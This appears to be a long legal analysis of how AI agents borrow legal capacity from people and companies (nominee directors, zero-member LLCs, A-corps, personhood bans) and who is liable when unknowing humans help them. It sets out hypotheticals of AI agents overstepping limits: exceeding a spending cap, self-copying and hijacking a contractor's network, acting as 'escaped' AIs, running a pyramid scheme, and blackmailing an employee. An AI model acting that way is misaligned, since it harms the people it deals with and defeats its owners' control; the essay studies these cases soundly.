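The North Korean workers had to find Americans willing to lend their names. Most AI agents don't need this, because an agent acts with the legal capacity of whoever deploys it. When a shopping agent orders printer paper, its owner has bought the paper and owes the money. An agent needs somebody else's name only when this arrangement fails or when its owner would rather not be named.

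### The agent as a tool

In the United States, the main rules come from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that nearly every state has adopted. Under UETA, an "electronic agent" is a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, and two such programs can make a binding contract even if nobody has read it. The term is misleading, because in agency law the principal and the agent must both be persons, as Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) quotes the usual view that programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so a court would treat an AI agent that orders paper as a tool, much like a fax machine.

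Scholz (2018) doubts that UETA is adequate for contracts made by algorithms. Its drafters had basic automation in mind, but courts could read its wording as validating every supposed contract made with an algorithm, simply because the contract is electronic. Scholz warns that this reading would create openings for fraud and market manipulation and let companies avoid answering for what their algorithms do.

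In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a case before Singapore's highest court, a trader's program had sold ether at about 250 times the market price after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange reversed the trades and argued that they were void because of a mistake about the price. The court held that the exchange had broken its contract with the trader. Because no person had agreed to the individual trades, the majority asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the program. This test works for software that does only what somebody wrote. But a language model may agree to a price that nobody set in its code, in which case the programmer's knowledge may be of little help.

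The tool rule is also hard to apply when an agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose an owner tells an agent to spend up to $500 on chairs, and it signs a contract for $5,000. An employee who did this might still bind the employer, if the employer had given the seller good reason to think the employee could agree to that amount. Courts can't apply that rule directly to a tool. They could make the owner bear the risk of whatever the tool does, which is simple but hard on owners. Or they could borrow from agency law, where Scholz looks for a solution, and ask what the seller had reason to believe.

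An agent may also go on trading after its owner has died or lost interest, if somebody has paid for its computing in advance and it controls some cryptocurrency. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, takes two terms for such cases from Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind. An "orphan" AI has lost its principal, and an "escaped" AI acts beyond its owner's control. A dead owner's estate would presumably include the software, but the heirs can't take charge of it if they don't know it exists.

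Sometimes nobody can work out whose AI agent took an action. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a household that lets an AI assistant speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults cheaper agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI visits because the household's network has been using a defence contractor's network. An agent that approved the routing can't be traced to anyone, and several others no longer exist.

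A careful landlord won't sign a lease with an AI agent unless a person is named on it, so an agent with no owner to name has to find someone else whose name it can use.

### Directors who sign what they are told

A nominee holds a legal position in name while someone or something else makes the decisions. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) explains how an AI system could use one. Software that already controls a company's voting shares, perhaps through a second company, could elect a human director, give the director instructions, and replace any director who refuses. In Delaware, where many American companies register, a majority shareholder can remove a director without notice.

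An AI-run enterprise could get human directors from firms in offshore centres, which already supply nominees in bulk. Under the usual contracts, the nominee acts on instructions from an "authorized person" and resigns on request. Some nominees also sign a power of attorney that lets the client act in their name. LoPucki cites a newspaper investigation that found two people listed as directors of more than 4,000 companies each. Someone working 2,000 hours a year could give each company at most half an hour a year, too little time to notice that the instructions came from software.

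The law makes no exception for such directors. In virtually every country, directors must act in what they believe to be the company's best interests, whoever appointed them. A director who signs whatever a system decides, without forming any belief about it, is therefore probably in breach of duty from the first signature. LoPucki argues that people routinely break this rule with little consequence. A controlling shareholder who gives the orders is unlikely to sue a director for obeying them. The danger for the nominee comes later, if the company fails and a liquidator investigates who approved the payments.

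A British company has to disclose any "shadow director," a person whose instructions its directors are accustomed to follow. This includes someone who acts through nominee directors. Software isn't a person, so the rule would apply to whoever controls the software, if anyone does.

Other nominees serve as trustees or account holders. A trustee holds property for someone else's benefit, but an AI agent can't be a beneficiary, so it would have no claim if the trustee stopped obeying it. In a dispute, a court would look for a human beneficiary, a charitable purpose or the person who put up the money. An account holder who moves money on an agent's instructions is responsible to the bank for the transfer, much as the money mules were.

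Many countries require at least one human being in a company. LoPucki compared the company type most favorable to software in each of eight jurisdictions. Some of these laws have changed since 2018, including China's.

| Company type | Human the law required | Who received shareholders' names |
|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | None | Nobody |
| Ras Al Khaimah offshore company | None | The public |
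| United Kingdom company | One director | The public |
| Chinese LLC | One director and one supervisor | The government, for the founders |
| German GmbH | One director | The public |
| Japanese LLC | One representative | The government |
| Indian limited liability partnership | Two designated partners | The government |
| Swiss LLC | One managing director | The public |

The human often has very little to do. India's designated partners have to file the partnership's documents and are liable for penalties if it breaks the rules, but they don't have to decide anything. Switzerland is stricter, because its managing directors have duties they can't hand to anyone else. Elsewhere, LoPucki thinks software could mostly hire the required person and give them instructions. These rules guarantee that there is somebody to punish, but they also create a steady demand for people willing to take on that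 liability.

A listed company in the United States would be harder for software to take over, because anyone who controls more than 5% of the shares has to disclose that control. A large shareholder with no visible human owner would attract investigators, and nominee shareholders who falsely claimed the voting power as their own would be committing securities fraud. LoPucki expects that reputable directors would be easy to recruit, however, since large companies typically paid them $200,000 to $400,000 a year for four to eight meetings.

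### What ownership registers can show

Private companies are easier to hide behind. LoPucki describes an experiment in which the researcher J. C. Sharman asked 54 firms in 22 countries to form a company for a fictitious consultancy. Of the 45 that gave a valid reply, 17 asked only for a credit card and a postal address. Sharman obtained a Nevada corporation whose documents didn't mention him, and opened an account for it at a large American bank using a scan of a driving licence with an old address. LoPucki ran a smaller test with a Delaware corporation that had no directors. Its 2016 annual report named none, but Delaware accepted the fee and listed the company as in good standing.

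Governments have since tightened these rules, and one has loosened them again. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to make American companies identify their owners. LoPucki had thought such a bill had little chance, and cited an estimate that an earlier version had a 1% chance of passing. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, leaving the duty only on foreign companies registered to do business there. European Union countries must keep registers of beneficial owners, the people who really own or control a company, but in 2022 the EU's highest court struck down the rule that opened these registers to the general public. Britain's register is public, and since November 2025 new directors have had to verify their identity.

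An identity check would have stopped Sharman's simpler tricks, but not a nominee with a genuine passport and address. Even a good register, which confirms that the person claiming to own or run a company exists, can't show whether that person decides anything. If software really did run a company and nobody benefited from it, there might be no one who could truthfully be named, and a blank entry looks more suspicious than a stranger's name. Better registers therefore probably make human fronts more valuable, although they also give the police a real person to find.

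### A company without members

In 2014 Bayern, in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggested that software might not need a permanent human front at all. An LLC, or limited liability company, is an American company whose owners are called members. They can write its internal rules almost as they like, in a contract called the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method in four steps:

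1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular software system decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company the equipment the system runs on and any rights over the software.
4. The founder withdraws, and the company has no members.

The software is still not a legal person, but the company is. It can own a house, sign a lease or sue a supplier, and its operating agreement treats the software's decisions as the company's. Bayern claims only these basic legal powers and leaves constitutional rights aside. The software can be simple, but it must get a lawyer if somebody sues the company, or the company will lose by default. Bayern suggests putting a lawyer on retainer from the start.

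The obvious objection to the fourth step is that American statutes generally dissolve an LLC that has lost its last member. The default grace period is 180 days in New York and 90 days under the uniform act that many states follow. Bayern replies that the operating agreement can change these defaults and that Virginia sets no default period. Even after dissolution, the company can go to court and sell its property while it winds up its affairs, which may take years.

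Bayern's main critic is Scherer, who wrote *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). According to Bayern, Scherer relies on New York law's definition of an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons" to conclude that a company with no members is no longer an LLC. He also takes the statute's "him or her" as a sign that legislators expected humans to be in charge. Both points reflect a broader argument that judges would find the result absurd and refuse to allow it.

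Bayern has the stronger argument about wording. The New York definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute provides for periods without members. Companies have managed other companies for decades, regardless of the pronouns in the statutes. Several states also let people register "shelf" LLCs, which have no members until someone buys them. But these are a poor precedent for a company designed never to have another member, because they are only waiting for their first. LoPucki, who worries that software will control companies, also calls Bayern's reading of the statutes questionable.

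German lawyers have argued since 1915 about whether a company can continue without members. A German company can lose its only member by accident, for instance if it inherits its own shares. Bayern, Burri and colleagues report in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* that a few scholars would let such a company continue indefinitely, but the prevailing view is that it can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves.

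Bayern offers other methods if the fourth step fails. In one, the founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company still has the other as its sole member, so the dissolution rule doesn't apply. LoPucki accepts that this would work.

Another method keeps the human members but makes them powerless. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum to become members of an LLC whose rules can change only if 990 of them agree. Twenty are paid a little more to promise always to vote no, so there can never be more than 980 votes in favour. An LLC with four sympathetic members, who could interfere with the software only by unanimous consent, would work nearly as well. In both versions, people supply legal capacity by being listed as members and doing nothing. Most of the thousand would probably never learn what the company did.

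As for absurdity, Bayern asks how the matter would reach a judge. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when it is worth $390,000, the neighbours learn that a robot lives there. It is hard to say what wrong they have suffered, or who should get the house if the company dissolves. By then the company may also have made thousands of other contracts with people who did nothing wrong. These problems give a court good reason to hesitate before undoing past transactions, but a weaker reason to let the company carry on.

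Bayern's 2019 defence cites no court that had accepted or rejected such a company, and Brensing still called the possibility theoretical in 2026. LoPucki's directorless corporation shows that a registry's acceptance proves little, because a clerk who accepts a filing hasn't made a legal ruling. Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, reports, however, that several states had changed their business law to accommodate companies run entirely through computer code. A recognised form can protect participants from personal liability, since courts have been willing to treat token holders in an unincorporated DAO as partners. Bayern's argument needs only one favourable state, because other states normally apply the law of the place where a company registered to its internal affairs.

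### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki calls a legal entity that software controls without human participation an "algorithmic entity". He expects such entities to do best in crime, because having no body makes them hard to catch and impossible to punish. One might match assassins with customers and launder its fees through layers of shell companies. Founders could have milder motives, such as promoting their own products or ensuring their money goes where they want after they die.

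He doubts that governments would stop them. An entity can avoid one country's rules by moving to another, and governments that earn money by registering companies don't want to drive customers away. In 2005, more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue came from registering companies.

LoPucki goes too far in calling algorithmic entities "inevitable". Human criminals already use anonymous companies, so the software mainly removes the person at the top whom the police could arrest. In LoPucki's own description, people still open the entity's bank accounts, meet its customers and appear for it in court, and any of them could be a witness. A court can also freeze a company's money without knowing who owns it.

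However, falling costs have strengthened LoPucki's case. He estimated that a computer able to run a modified copy of IBM's Watson would cost $500,000 to $1 million. Luna ran a shop, though not very well, on a commercial model that any business can rent.

LoPucki would ban software from controlling companies and require every company to reveal its owners. He admits that competition between governments makes this unlikely. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because a company whose human director obeys software looks like any other company. It would give founders who might have tried a zero-member LLC a reason to hire a nominee instead.

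### Giving the agent a company of its own

Arbel and colleagues would let AI agents run companies openly. They distinguish two kinds of identity that the law needs. "Thin" identity connects each action by an AI to a human principal, as banks connect transactions to customers. "Thick" identity distinguishes a lasting agent with reasonably stable goals from the many copies and helpers, so that a penalty falls on the agent that did the harm.

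Their solution to both is the "A-corp", a company that identifiable humans own and AIs run. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and an action would legally count as the company's only if it was done with that certificate. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited permissions to other agents. A supplier could check the certificate before shipping anything, and a victim would know which company to sue. The owners would be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

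The A-corp would also hold its own money. Arbel and colleagues argue that the AIs controlling it would share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since others might waste the money. A fine would then hurt the agents responsible, whether or not they are conscious. This could answer the worry that punishment can't deter software, but it assumes that the agents keep track of their goals and losses.

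An A-corp would need no human director and no stranger to sign its leases, so it would reduce demand for those fronts. But it would still need a human owner, and someone with bad intentions would look for a nominee to fill that role. Banks' identity checks similarly made an ordinary customer's account worth borrowing. Nominees who understood the risk of the owner's liability would charge more. That liability would do less to deter those who didn't understand it, and the mule records suggest that such people aren't hard to find. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to adopt the form voluntarily, so they also consider making it compulsory.

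Brensing's proposal keeps people closer to the business. An AI would run an operating company with a fixed purpose, and a holding company under human control would own it, bear the ultimate liability and be able to reverse the arrangement. Brensing, an independent researcher with the AGI Rights Project, is developing a pilot with limited companies in the EU. The scheme is cautious and uses existing company law, but it doesn't reduce the number of people an AI needs. The holding company needs human controllers, and if the operating company were a German GmbH, it would need a human director too. These people would at least know what they were part of, but they could still end up as supervisors only on paper.

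### Dividing personhood into parts

In October 2025 Leibo and colleagues proposed a form of AI personhood that Brensing summarises as a "flexible bundle of obligations", a set of rights and duties that lawmakers could adjust to each use. For example, an agent might be able to hold a deposit and answer a claim in court, but not own land or control other companies. As with a corporation, these rights and duties would not depend on whether the agent is conscious.

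This proposal could reduce the demand for fronts more than the others, because it could directly give an agent the rights it now borrows from people. An agent that could contract in its own name, up to the value of its deposit, could hire a van without a person's help. It would still need a person for every right that lawmakers withheld, and those would probably be the rights with the most potential for harm.

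If an AI agent can't pay for the damage it causes, the loss falls on the people it deals with. If an agent with a $5,000 deposit causes $50,000 of damage, the victim is $45,000 short unless somebody else is also liable. Brensing quotes Hadfield and Koh, who say that agents with legal personhood would need assets a court could seize. That helps only if the assets are large enough to cover the damage, and an owner who could shift liability onto an agent with few assets would have an incentive to do so.

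### Forbidding AI personhood

Some American states are moving the other way. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted nine state legislatures that had introduced bills or enacted laws against AI personhood or related claims about AI consciousness and moral status. AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) and the Ohio General Assembly give more detail on two of them.

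| State | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Enacted in 2022 |
| North Dakota | Enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | Enacted in 2024 |
| Tennessee | Passed both houses in April 2026 and went to the governor |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026 |
| Ohio | Still in a House committee in March 2026 |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Pending in June 2026 |

Tennessee's bill may already be in force. The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending at the end of June, but a bill in Tennessee can become law without the governor's signature. Some of the other pending bills may have died, since most state legislatures adjourn before summer.

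The enacted laws denying AI personhood vary in scope. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Idaho's also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment, and Utah's adds plants, land and the weather. The Regulatory Review objects that such laws settle the question permanently while research on AI cognition is still coming out.

A law that only denies personhood to AI changes little for an AI-run business. Bayern never claimed that the software was a person, and LoPucki regards it as property. The legal person is the company, which such a law leaves in place. AI agents would still get legal capacity from people and companies, as they do now.

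The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further. It would bar AI systems from marrying and from holding decision-making roles in companies, according to Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). Its sponsor, Representative Claggett, wants courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". That aim is sensible when a person is using an AI agent as an excuse, but a business that wanted to keep its AI manager could give a person the title and have them approve whatever the agent proposed, or it could try registering in another state. If the business then did some harm, an Ohio court would have a person to hold responsible, but that person may well have made none of the decisions.

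## The legal liability of people who did not know

A criminal court would judge people who help an AI agent by what they did and what they knew at the time. Most serious crimes require both a forbidden act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*), such as intention or knowledge. For example, someone who takes a stranger's suitcase at an airport isn't a thief if she thought it was hers.

The act and the guilty mind can belong to different people. In *Rex v Saunders and Archer*, from the 1570s, a man tried to kill his wife by giving her a poisoned apple. She gave it to their daughter, who ate it and died. The court found him guilty of murdering the daughter and held that his wife was innocent because she didn't know about the poison.

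That case is a slightly awkward example, because Saunders never meant to use his wife to reach the child. *R v Michael* (1840) is clearer. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse decided the baby didn't need it and left it on the mantelpiece, where the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, even though the poison had reached the baby in a way she hadn't planned.

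Lawyers call people like the nurse's son "innocent agents" ("agent" here means a human being, not software). *Accomplices, Principals and Causation* explains that the instigator counts as the one who committed the crime, not as a helper. Williams (1992) notes in *Innocent Agency and Causation* that the instigator can't be an accessory to what the innocent agent did, because the innocent agent committed no crime.

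The doctrine assigns guilt to the person who gave the instructions, but only if that person had a guilty mind. The Attorney-General's Department's *Innocent agency*, an Australian government guide, requires that the defendant procured the other person's conduct as their agent. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to have somebody poisoned, and it hires an unsuspecting courier to deliver the poison. The user is in much the same position as the mother in *Michael*. If the user asked for something lawful and the AI agent chose the poison by itself, the courier still delivered it, but no person had the guilty mind that the doctrine requires.

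### Krook's five scenarios

The legal researcher Joshua Krook calls this a responsibility gap in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, meaning a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of blame or liability. Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004 for harm done by machines whose makers could neither predict nor control them. Krook works through five scenarios, mostly under English law, and asks who would be criminally liable in each. The table leaves out the AI agent because it is not liable in any of them.

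| Scenario | User | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond a lawful instruction | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| The user wants the crime | Yes | Possibly, if negligent | Depends on knowledge or wilful ignorance |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users give instructions | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge or wilful ignorance |
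| Agents direct other agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

In one scenario, a user gives an agent a lawful instruction to "make me lots of money". The agent designs an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people on Fiverr to set up a company and organise meetings. The user returns weeks later and is shocked. In another scenario, the user plans to rob a bank. He gets round the model's safeguards, and the agent hires people to rent a van, drive it and teach him to pick locks. This user is plainly guilty, regardless of what the van driver knew.

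A user can also hide behind a shell company or a proxy. Krook notes that the hired worker might then be the only person the police can find, which would give the police a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible. If there are several users, each may have contributed only part of the instruction. When agents direct other agents, the work may pass through separate branches, like the cells of a terrorist organisation. The agents may also run on models from several companies.

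Krook considers four parties in each of five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. By his count, a party is clearly liable in one, could be liable in ten, and is not liable in nine. This count exaggerates the gap in liability. Five of the nine outcomes are for the AI agent, which can't be liable in any scenario under current law. There is also no gap when one party isn't liable but another is. For example, the van driver may be innocent, but the bank robber can still be tried.

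A gap exists only if everyone in a row of the table escapes liability, which could happen in every scenario except the bank robbery. But a hidden user may well be guilty, and the difficulty is finding evidence. A new criminal offence wouldn't help the police find him. The same is largely true of several users who each know what they are doing. The law itself has a gap only where agents, alone or in groups, choose a crime nobody wanted. Groups are harder to deal with. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can emerge between agents, where no single organisation's controls can reach, and it is then difficult to say what any one owner should have done differently.

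Even Krook's example leaves less of a gap in liability than he suggests. In Britain, running a pyramid scheme aimed at consumers is an offence that doesn't require proof of intent, although a trader who took reasonable precautions has a defence. The shocked user might therefore have to show how he supervised the agent. He can also no longer claim ignorance if he keeps the money after finding out where it came from.

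### How well his cases hold up

Krook also considers an agent that commits a worse crime than its user intended. He says a user who foresaw the worse crime as a possible outcome is liable, and cites *Chan Wing-siu* (1985). Under that decision, if two people set out to commit one crime and one of them committed another, the other person was guilty of both if he had foreseen that this might happen and carried on.

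The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), ten years before Krook wrote. Hughes and Toulson explained that the courts had wrongly equated foresight with an intention to assist, when foresight is only evidence of that intention. An accessory, meaning someone who helps or encourages a crime, must intend to do so and must know the facts that make the conduct criminal. Krook states roughly this test earlier in the same paper, so his later use of *Chan Wing-siu* is hard to explain.

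Hughes and Toulson illustrate the older and now restored approach with two men who went out to steal apples in 1831. One hit a watchman with a bludgeon. The other was guilty of the attack only if the two had shared a purpose of using extreme violence against anyone who tried to catch them. Suppose a user tells an agent to steal a rival's customer list, and it blackmails an employee to get it. Under *Chan Wing-siu*, a prosecutor would have argued that the user foresaw the blackmail. Now the prosecutor has to persuade a jury that the user intended it, at least if it proved necessary. Correcting Krook's account of the law therefore widens the responsibility gap he describes.

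It is also unclear whether anyone can be an accessory to an AI agent. Krook says a hired worker can be, because courts can convict a helper even when they can't convict the main offender. The Attorney-General's Department reads the equivalent Australian rule more narrowly. Under that reading, the prosecution must still prove the main offender's guilt, even if the offender was never tried, and an AI agent can't be guilty of a crime.

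In the English case *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus conductor signalled to the driver that it was safe to reverse, and the bus hit two pedestrians. Because the driver had not been careless, the conductor could not be guilty of helping him to drive carelessly. In *R v Millward* (1994), which Krook cites, an employer was guilty of procuring an offence even though the worker who performed the act was innocent. The employer had sent the worker out with a tractor whose trailer hitch was in poor repair, and the trailer broke loose and killed someone. However, the tractor had a human driver, and it is unclear whether a court would treat software as capable of performing the forbidden act. A worker who knowingly helps an AI agent with a crime that no person is committing might escape liability as an accessory, unless the worker's own act is a crime.

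Hughes and Toulson confirm Krook's account of *Johnson v Youden* (1950), in which a builder took £250 more for a house than the regulations allowed. Two of the solicitors who handled the sale didn't know about the extra payment, so they weren't accessories to his offence. This is reassuring for anyone who does a limited professional task for a client who hasn't disclosed their plans.

In *Cogan and Leak* (1976), Leak persuaded his friend Cogan that Leak's wife consented to sex with Cogan, when she did not. A jury convicted Cogan of rape, although Krook writes that nobody charged him. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction and upheld Leak's. Cogan's mistake excused him only because an honest belief in consent was then a defence even if it was unreasonable. Since the Sexual Offences Act 2003, the belief has had to be reasonable. The case is still good evidence that the person who arranges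 a crime can be guilty of it, but it is a poor guide to which mistakes excuse the person who carries it out.

The Serious Crime Act 2007 made intentionally assisting a crime an offence whether or not anybody goes on to commit it. A worker who rents a getaway van and knows what it is for can be guilty even if the robber abandons the plan. Krook also says that people who assist a planned crime are immune if the user changes his mind, unless they encouraged him, but that overlooks the Act.

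### One courier and several parcels

For example, a courier accepts £40 to collect a sealed parcel from a locker and take it to a flat. An AI agent placed the order, but she sees only a username. The parcel contains a cloned key card, which a burglar uses that night to enter an office. The courier has helped the burglar, but under English law she is not guilty, because she didn't know the facts that made it a crime. Her liability doesn't depend on whether the client was a person or software.

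**She knows roughly what is planned.** The client mentions that the parcel is for a break-in but doesn't say where or when. That is probably enough to make her an accessory. Hughes and Toulson cite the case of Maxwell, who guided a car to a country inn for a terrorist organisation. He knew the men in the car were going to attack the inn but not that they would use a bomb. He was guilty because the bombing was within the range of crimes he had intentionally helped with.

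**She avoids finding out.** The fee is now £400, and the client tells her not to read the label. She thinks the parcel is almost certainly for a burglary, so she covers the label with tape before she can see it. This is wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning it. English courts also treat deliberately avoiding the facts as strong evidence of knowledge, and sometimes as equivalent to it. Leaving an ordinary sealed parcel shut, as couriers routinely do, isn't wilful blindness.

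A courier carries a parcel containing £20,000 from a fraud and suspects that the money came from a crime. Suspicion alone would not make her an accessory to burglary, but it can be enough for money laundering under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002. The Court of Appeal held in *R v Da Silva* (2006) that a person suspects something if they think there is a more than fanciful possibility that the relevant facts exist, which is a much lower threshold than wilful blindness.

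Suppose a client asks a courier to leave a parcel that smells of petrol beside a heater in a stairwell. She realises that it might catch fire and leaves it there anyway. If it does, she is likely to be guilty of arson because she was reckless, even if she didn't know why the client wanted it there. Since *R v G* (2003), English courts have tested recklessness by asking whether the defendant was aware of the risk and whether it was unreasonable to take it.

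**She doesn't think about the risk.** She notices the smell but is distracted by a podcast. She isn't reckless, because she isn't aware of any danger. If the fire damages only the building, she may owe compensation for negligence (failing to take reasonable care), but she probably hasn't committed a crime. If somebody dies, prosecutors could charge her with gross negligence manslaughter. They would need to show that there was a serious and obvious risk of death and that her carelessness was bad enough to be criminal. Legislators can also make less serious carelessness a crime, as Singapore did with negligent money laundering by money mules.

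A courier who knows she has a parcel can be in possession of the drugs inside it under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, even if she does not know what it contains. She has a defence if she neither believed nor suspected, nor had reason to suspect, that it contained a controlled drug. The words "reason to suspect" mean that an honest courier can still be guilty if she missed something obvious.

**Suppose the parcel contains a stun gun disguised as a torch.** Possessing one is a strict liability offence, so the prosecution doesn't have to prove that the courier knew what it was. In *R v Deyemi* (2007), two men said they had thought their stun gun was a torch, and the Court of Appeal held that this was no defence. The courier could therefore be guilty even if she had opened the parcel and mistaken the stun gun for a torch. Her ignorance would matter mainly to her sentence.

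A helper is better protected than a courier here. Hughes and Toulson would require proof that someone who only introduced the courier to the client knew the facts that made her possession illegal, even though she can be guilty without knowing them. The courier is also not strictly an innocent agent, because she has committed an offence. The Law Commission's *Participating in Crime* (2007) listed innocent agency and causing someone else to commit a no-fault offence among the specific problems with English law.

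### Token holders who became partners

In civil cases, where the claimant usually wants compensation, not knowing is often a weaker defence. American courts have come closest to addressing who is liable for a software-run business in three cases about decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members typically vote with digital tokens. In California, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". Each partner is normally liable for all of the partnership's debts. A claimant with a $10 million judgment can collect all of it from one rich partner, who then has to recover the others' shares from them.

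The American derivatives regulator, the CFTC, sued Ooki DAO in 2022 for offering illegal leveraged trading. In December of that year, a federal court in California held that the DAO was an unincorporated association that the regulator could sue. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* records that the case ended in a default judgment for the CFTC. The DAO did not appear, so nobody fully tested the arguments. The judgment was against the DAO and did not order any named token holder to pay.

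*Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023) concerned the same organisation under its earlier name. A hacker had tricked one of its developers and stolen about $55 million, and customers sued people who allegedly held its voting tokens. The court refused to dismiss the negligence claims against alleged partners. At that stage a court assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so the ruling didn't establish that any of them was a partner or had been negligent.

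Judge Chhabria (2024) gives the fullest discussion, in *Samuels v. Lido DAO*. Andrew Samuels had bought about 132 of Lido's tokens on an exchange and lost money. He argued that Lido should have registered the tokens as securities, and that four investment firms were its partners. Lido was difficult to notify, so the court allowed service by alternative means, and a *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint* appeared on Lido's discussion forum.

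A company called Dolphin then appeared in the case and argued that Lido was only autonomous software and so could not be sued. Chhabria rejected this argument at the pleading stage. The complaint made Lido sound like an organisation run by people, with a treasury, more than 70 employees and decisions made by votes of its token holders. Dolphin replied that the votes were just "polls".

Chhabria looked for meaningful participation in running the business, so holding a token was not enough to make someone a partner. Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly stayed in the case because they had allegedly helped to govern Lido or planned to. He dismissed the claim against a fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because the complaint showed only that it had bought tokens and attracted some praise. He accepted that later evidence might show the partnership to be wider or narrower.

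Two court decisions in 2025 left open the question of who is a partner. In February the court refused to certify the ruling for an early appeal, according to the National Law Review's *Can Investors Themselves Be Liable For A Failure To Register* (2025). In October, in a class action over another token sale, a federal appeals court held that the partners of a DAO had waited too long to ask for private arbitration, as Mealey's *9th Circuit* (2025) reports.

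*Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that someone who buys a token later could take on potentially limitless liability for what the organisation did before. That is probably too pessimistic, because under California's partnership statute new partners aren't personally liable for obligations that arose before they joined, although this protection doesn't cover obligations that arise afterwards.

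These cases pose little risk to an AI agent's courier, who is paid for a delivery and doesn't own any of the business. The risk is greater for someone who agrees to be named as a co-owner of an AI-run venture, takes a share of the profits and occasionally votes, because that person could become a partner without meaning to. Registering a company would normally avoid this, although a company with no members is legally doubtful. But the investors in *Samuels* knew what Lido did, so we can infer little from the case about a co-owner who had been deceived about the business itself.

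### Who employs a person managed by software

A worker who has done nothing wrong may still need to know who their employer is, for instance to claim unpaid wages. An AI agent cannot legally be an employer. At Andon Market, the employer was clearly Andon Labs, which had formally hired the staff. When an agent hires through a marketplace, the employer could be the business that deployed the agent, the marketplace or, much less plausibly, the company that developed the model.

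Courts look at who controls the work in practice, and they accept that a company can exercise control through software. In *Uber v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that Uber's drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage and paid holiday, although their contracts described them as independent. Uber's app set the fares and could log out drivers who turned down too many trips. A business that gave the same powers to an AI agent would find it hard to argue that nobody was in control.

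The courier with one £40 job is almost certainly self-employed. If she worked six days a week for the same agent, and it set her routes and pay and cut her off when she refused a job, she would have a good claim to be a worker of whichever business ran the agent. Her status also affects anyone she injures, because an employer normally has to pay for injuries that an employee carelessly causes at work, but a customer doesn't usually have to pay for those caused by an independent contractor. If the self-employed courier knocks down a cyclist, the cyclist has a claim against her and her insurer, and probably none against the agent's owner.

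European Union countries have until 2 December 2026 to apply the Platform Work Directive, which presumes that workers are employees when a platform directs and controls their work. It also requires a human to make any decision to dismiss a worker or close their account. The presumption may not help people on a site that merely lists jobs. If the agent's owner is unknown, the worker cannot use any of these rules to identify an employer, but could try to show that the marketplace had enough control to count as one.

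### Who should be liable

Krook would close the responsibility gap mainly by making more people liable. He proposes strict liability for users and hired workers where the risks of AI agents are common knowledge, and strict liability for developers for risks to society as a whole. He would also make it a crime to knowingly bypass a model's safeguards. He rejects punishing the AI agent, because a user could open a new account and start again.

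The best argument for strict liability is that it removes people's incentive to lie about what they knew. The records of money mules show how hard it is to tell who really didn't know, and strict liability spares prosecutors from having to decide. It might also make people more careful.

But strict liability for hired workers punishes the people least able to find out what they are part of. The courier can't see the agent's instructions or its other orders, and strict liability wouldn't change that. Krook hardly defends this part of the proposal. He announces strict liability at the beginning and end of his paper, but the section on hired workers argues only for a duty to take reasonable care, for example by making checks before accepting a huge transfer of money. A courier who made every sensible check would have met that duty but could still be guilty under strict liability.

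Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence helps to show who should be checking. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he suggested that skipping a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Krook describes the comparison as between the AI system's risk and its usefulness, which would favour developers far more. Suppose one delivery in 10,000 does £20,000 of damage, so that P × L is £2. These figures are invented, and the table assumes that each precaution would prevent the harm.

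| Who could act | Precaution | Cost per delivery (B) | Negligent to skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | Open and identify every parcel | £6 | No |
| Business that deployed the agent | Have a person read each order | £1 | Yes |
| Marketplace | Compare all the orders from one account | £0.05 | Yes |

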